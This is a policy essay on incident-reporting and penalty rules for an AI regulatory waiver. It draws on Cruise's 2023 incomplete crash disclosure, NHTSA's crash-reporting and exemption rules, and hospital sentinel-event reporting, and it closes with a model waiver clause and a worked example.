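| A complete report of a fault that the developer has contained | Acknowledges it, asks questions and agrees a date for the repair | None |
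| A fault that could recur before the repair is ready | Adds a safeguard, such as a doctor's signature for the affected drug | None, and the safeguard ends when the repair passes its tests |
| An uncontained fault that is likely to cause serious harm | Pauses the affected part of the system, or all of it | The developer gets the lost time back at the end of the term |
| A serious fault that repeated repairs have not fixed | Ends the exemption for whatever nobody can make safe | Partial or full loss, without a penalty |
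| A late or incomplete report that the developer corrects itself | Warns the developer and has it recheck its earlier reports | None for a first lapse |
| Facts that the developer knew and withheld, falsified or destroyed | Fines the developer and withdraws the waiver | Full loss |

A developer that reports a dangerous fault may face a pause, but if it hides the fault, it faces the pause and also loses its waiver.

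### The Cruise crash

Cruise, a self-driving taxi company owned mostly by General Motors, lost its California permits in 2023 over a crash that it had reported within hours but not in full. The permits were valuable. On 10 August, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC, 2023) announced that Cruise could charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any time of day. The most detailed account of what followed comes from an inquiry by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose report Cruise (2024) made public.

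At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian, throwing them into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, hit the pedestrian and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet.

The first news stories blamed the Cruise car and left out the Nissan, and Cruise's executives spent the night trying to correct them. At 3:45 a.m. an engineer posted in a channel with 77 employees that the car seemed to have moved with the pedestrian underneath. More than 100 people attended a 6 a.m. meeting where the dragging was discussed. Cruise then briefed four sets of officials, including the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues California's permits for driverless cars, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator.

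| Officials | What Cruise told them on 3 October | When Cruise gave them the full facts |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | The video cut out during a morning call, and nobody mentioned the dragging. The written report left it out. | By video that afternoon; in a written report on 3 November |
| DMV | Nobody mentioned the dragging, and the two sides disagree about which footage Cruise showed. | By video on 13 October |
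| City police, fire and transport officials | The full video played without trouble. | At the meeting, when the officials asked |
| CPUC | A phone call left out the dragging, and the two sides disagree about whether Cruise offered the video. | By video on 19 October |

Cruise's staff had planned to show the video without explaining it and then answer any questions. But notes from their preparation for the NHTSA call record a company lawyer's view that the car's second movement was the "biggest issue candidly". Two employees had heard second-hand that a colleague was relieved after the DMV meeting that nobody had asked about it. The DMV eventually learned of the dragging from another government agency.

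Engineers also asked on 3 October whether Cruise should take its cars off the road until they had a fix. The chief executive and chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify doing so, and the cars kept carrying passengers in San Francisco with the same fault for three more weeks. The DMV could have stopped them, but it did not have the full facts for much of that time.

### What it cost the company

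On 24 October 2023, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits to test and to operate driverless cars, with no end date (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). Cruise soon paused its driverless cars in other states, and in November it recalled 950 vehicles to change their software.

The fines came later and were small. In January 2024 the CPUC asked Cruise to justify its offer of $75,000 and suggested $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days the commission had gone without the full details. Cruise paid the higher figure that June and agreed to send the commission collision reports, according to Carrier Management (2024). NBC Bay Area reported that Cruise's passenger permit stayed suspended. The injured pedestrian received an $8 million settlement, according to SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian-Dragging Incident, But Avoids Independent Investigation* (2024).

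In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million under NHTSA's *Consent Order*, which concerned the two written reports that had omitted the dragging. The order lasts two years, and NHTSA can add a third. The order required Cruise to submit a plan for better reporting and to update the agency every 90 days on its operations, software changes, traffic violations and safety measures. Cruise had rechecked its earlier crash reports and added missing details to four of them. An AI agency should ask for the same kind of recheck after any incomplete report, because whatever caused one omission may have caused others.

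Two months later Cruise settled a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record to influence its investigation. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise had to pay a $500,000 fine, run a safety compliance programme and submit annual reports, and could be prosecuted if it broke the agreement within three years. Prosecutors gave it credit for publishing its internal inquiry, sharing evidence and parting with the employees responsible.

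The three fines total about $2.1 million. In December 2024 GM stopped funding Cruise's taxis and expected to save more than $1 billion a year by restructuring the company (GM, 2024), so the fines equaled less than a day of those savings. The suspension hurt Cruise far more, because the company still had not resumed driverless taxi rides when GM ended the funding.

### What other developers could learn from it

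This one case does not prove that a regulator can deter concealment by taking away a permit, and nobody has shown that other companies reported more fully afterwards. When GM announced the end of the business, it cited cost and competition and did not mention the suspension, so we can't simply treat the closure as a consequence of the concealment.

A competitor could even draw the opposite lesson, that a frank report would not have saved Cruise's testing permit. The California DMV (2023) gave two grounds for suspending it. One was that Cruise failed to disclose the car's second movement, which dragged the pedestrian. The other was that the cars might not respond safely when a pedestrian is hurt, and that ground would have applied even if Cruise had reported the dragging from the start.

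Cruise would probably have faced a milder outcome if it had been candid. Its recall filing of 2 November described an update that would have kept the car still, so a suspension for the software fault alone might have ended within a month or two. But the DMV also wanted to know why Cruise had not shared complete data at first, and one suspension covered both problems. If the DMV had issued a pause for the software and a separate suspension for the omission, other companies could have seen how much of the penalty Cruise might have avoided by being candid. An AI agency should issue two decisions in such a case, even if it announces them on the same day.

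Cruise's staff also did not act as if they were carefully weighing the odds of getting caught. They had reason to fear candour, since the DMV's director was due at their offices that day to discuss expanding the fleet. Yet they gave NHTSA the full video within hours and played it for city officials. Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents, interviewed 88 people and found no proof that anyone had set out to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad coordination and an "us versus them" attitude. Cruise and GM had hired the firm, and it did not interview the regulators, but its account of confusion is believable. A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the first written report, and the lawyer who approved it had discussed the dragging that morning.

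A severe penalty does little to correct confusion, so the agreement should also require the company to state the important facts in words, even when it attaches video or data, and to name one senior person who signs each report.

The inquiry also suggests defining concealment by what a company knew and when it told the agency. Cruise's lawyers knew about the dragging on 3 October, and the company's first written report to mention it reached NHTSA 31 days later. Such facts are much easier to establish than intent to deceive. If the agency had to prove intent, a company could blame a bad internet connection, and even an investigator with full access to the company's messages might not be able to refute that.

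This strict test could catch a company that was merely disorganised. A short period for correcting mistakes resolves most such cases. If Cruise had phoned the DMV on the afternoon of 3 October to say that the video might have frozen before the worst part, it would have deserved to be treated as a company that reported.

### Crash reports and exemptions for automated vehicles

NHTSA keeps the duty to report crashes separate from the exemptions it grants. Since 2021 a standing order has required named makers and operators of automated vehicles to report certain crashes, whether or not they have an exemption. AI regulators would do well to copy this. If the duty to report exists only as a condition of the exemption, a developer with something to hide could give up the exemption and stop reporting.

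The exemptions let companies run vehicles that lack parts required by federal safety standards, such as windscreen wipers on a driverless car. One programme was open only to foreign-made vehicles until April 2025, when NHTSA extended it to American ones, according to the Automotive Service Association's *Federal government announces less stringent rules for autonomous vehicles* (2025). Each exemption sets its own reporting terms. In 2020, under a different procedure, NHTSA gave the delivery company Nuro a two-year exemption for a small driverless vehicle without mirrors or a windscreen. It required Nuro to report on how the vehicles and their software performed and to consult the communities where they ran. NHTSA can end this kind of exemption early if it no longer serves the public interest or if the company obtained it with misleading information.

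NHTSA relaxed the crash-reporting order when it widened the exemptions. There had been talk of repeal, but Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* explains that NHTSA kept the order's basic structure and eased many of its requirements. The changes took effect on 16 June 2025.

| Change | What the regulator gains or loses |
|---|---|
| Companies have five days to report the most serious crashes, up from one | Fuller first reports, but later warnings |
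| Crashes with less than $1,000 of property damage no longer count on that ground alone | Less paperwork, but fewer signs of small faults |
| Companies need not file every month | No way to tell a month without crashes from a missing report |
| If one company reports a crash, others involved need not | No second account to compare with the first |

Mondaq's *DOT and NHTSA Announce Autonomous Vehicle Framework* describes the longer deadline, and FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025) lists the last two changes. The five-day limit applies to crashes involving, for example, a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment or a pedestrian, according to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes*. In *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* (2026), NHTSA applied to renew its authority to collect the reports for three more years.

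More time would not have helped in the Cruise case, because the company already had the missing fact when it filed its first written report, about 17 hours after the crash and almost 11 hours after the engineer's message. The last two changes matter more for underreporting. When a carmaker and a taxi operator both had to describe the same crash, NHTSA could notice if one account left something out. An AI agency should keep that check by asking both a model's developer and the company that deploys it to report.

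The changes also make it hard to compare the number of reports before and after June 2025.

Crash reports also contain little information about near misses. When NHTSA closed its investigation of Cruise, it counted 1,113 reports of conflicts between the company's cars and pedestrians, five of which were collisions. A rule that required reports only after a crash would have collected very few of these conflicts.

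### Hospitals that could avoid a bad status by reporting

The Joint Commission, a private body that accredits most American hospitals, has tried a bargain similar to the one in an AI waiver. Since the mid-1990s it has had a policy on *sentinel events*, which are unexpected events that kill or seriously harm a patient. In the policy's early years, such an event could put a hospital on "Accreditation Watch", a publicly visible status. In 1998 the Commission changed the policy so that a hospital could avoid this status by promptly reporting the event itself and following up with an acceptable analysis of the causes.

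The Commission reviewed 1,411 sentinel events in 2023, most of them reported voluntarily by the organisations where they happened, and it has long estimated that it hears of fewer than 2 percent of all such events. Hospitals' own reporting systems miss most harm to patients, so that estimate doesn't measure concealment.

Hospitals that did know about an event still had reasons not to report it. Their lawyers warned that an analysis sent to the Commission might lose its legal protection and reach the patient's lawyer. In response, the Commission let its reviewers read the analysis at the hospital without taking a copy. Staying silent was also fairly safe, because if the Commission learned of an event from a newspaper, the hospital could usually keep its standing by producing the analysis then.

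An AI agency would repeat that mistake if it let a developer cure concealment by filing the missing report after an auditor had found the incident. The Cruz bill's 30-day period for correcting any breach comes close to this. A chance to correct makes sense for a missed deadline or a blank field, but it gives a developer that hid an incident nothing to lose by waiting to see whether anyone finds out.

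### Relief that officials never withdraw

Suppose a million patients use the prescription service, the officials who approved it have praised it in public, and clinics have reassigned the staff who used to handle renewals. An auditor then finds that the company hid an incident. Withdrawing relief would upset the patients, embarrass the officials and give the clinics much more paperwork, so the officials would be tempted to only send a stern letter.

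A smaller penalty can deter more than a larger one if officials are much more likely to impose it. Suppose losing the waiver would cost a company $100 million, but officials would withdraw it in only one out of 20 cases of concealment. A company caught hiding something would then lose $5 million on average. A six-month ban on new customers might cost the company only $20 million, but if officials imposed it in four cases out of five, the average loss would be $16 million. The agreement could make the ban automatic as soon as an auditor finds concealment, while the agency decides whether to withdraw the waiver.

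The agency can also make withdrawal easier to carry out. When the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, the company could still test its cars with a human behind the wheel. Similarly, the prescription service could stay open if its waiver were withdrawn, but a doctor would again have to sign each renewal. The company with the waiver should keep a list of doctors who can take over, and test the arrangement once a year. If the head of the agency spares a company that hid an incident, the agency should have to publish the reasons.

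### A dangerous system that keeps running because its developer reported

An agency can also make the opposite mistake and respond too leniently to a report. When a developer reports a fault and promises a repair, the agency may let the system keep running because it doesn't want to punish candour. If another patient then gets hurt, people will fairly ask why the agency didn't act on the report.

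The agency needs a way to stop a system without accusing anyone. In February 2020, a passenger on a driverless EasyMile shuttle in Columbus, Ohio, fell when it braked suddenly. NHTSA halted passenger rides on EasyMile's shuttles, which ran in ten states under an exemption for imported vehicles. It let rides resume that spring after the company agreed to measures such as seat belts. EasyMile kept its exemption, and NHTSA did not have to establish who was at fault before halting the rides.

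A safety pause for AI could work the same way. The agency would describe the hazard, name the test the repaired system must pass, and limit the pause to the dangerous part. It would apply the same standard however it learned of the fault, so a developer would not get more lenient treatment by hiding one. A developer could also start a pause itself. Cruise's engineers raised that idea within a day of the crash, and their executives might have agreed more readily if a pause had not implied guilt or taken time off the permit.

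Customers may still leave during a pause, whatever its legal label, and the agency can reduce that loss only by keeping pauses narrow and short. Officials may also use long pauses to punish a company without having to prove anything. Regular written reviews and a right to appeal would limit this risk.

### A model condition

These rules could fit into one clause of the prescription waiver:

> The agency shall acknowledge each report within two working days and agree on repairs with the developer. If a fault is likely to cause serious harm before the developer can repair it, the agency or the developer may pause the affected part of the system. A pause is not a finding of fault. The agency shall state what the system must do to restart, review the pause every 14 days, and extend the waiver by the length of the pause. The developer shall correct an incomplete report within three days after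 any manager, lawyer or safety officer learns of the missing fact. If one of these people knew of a reportable event, and the developer withheld, falsified or destroyed information about it, the developer shall not take new customers and, after a hearing, the agency shall withdraw the waiver. The head of the agency may choose a lesser penalty but shall publish the reasons. The duty to report continues for as long as anyone uses the system.

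The clause names managers, lawyers and safety officers because a company should not lose its waiver over an incident that one frightened engineer hid from everyone else. Managers might then prefer not to know about incidents, but the agreement makes it harder for them to stay unaware by requiring monitoring and letting engineers report directly to the agency.

Suppose that in month 14 the system renews an antibiotic to which a patient has become allergic. The patient spends two nights in hospital, and an engineer finds the error in the logs.

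If the company reports the incident, the agency receives a short notice on Wednesday and acknowledges it on Thursday. The logs show that an update broke the allergy check for one family of antibiotics, which accounts for 2 percent of renewals. The company pauses automated renewals of those drugs, and doctors sign them instead. It tells the patient what happened and searches for others who received the same drugs. The repair takes 12 days, and the agency tests it with fictitious patients before the pause ends. If the two-year waiver is worth $100 million, pausing 2 percent of the service for 12 days costs about $33,000, and the company gets the time back. The company also pays for the patient's care, and a public summary names its product. The report does not count against the company when it applies to renew the waiver.

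If the company hides the problem, a manager tells the engineer to wait until after the renewal to report it. The allergy check stays broken, and three more patients fall ill over the next four months. In month 18 an auditor looks into a prescription renewal that a pharmacist had cancelled, traces the error to the update and finds the manager's message. The agency pauses antibiotic renewals that day, as it would have in month 14 if the company had reported the problem, and the company can't take new customers. The company can no longer cure the breach by filing a report. After a hearing in month 20, the agency fines the company and withdraws the waiver, and doctors go back to signing every prescription renewal.
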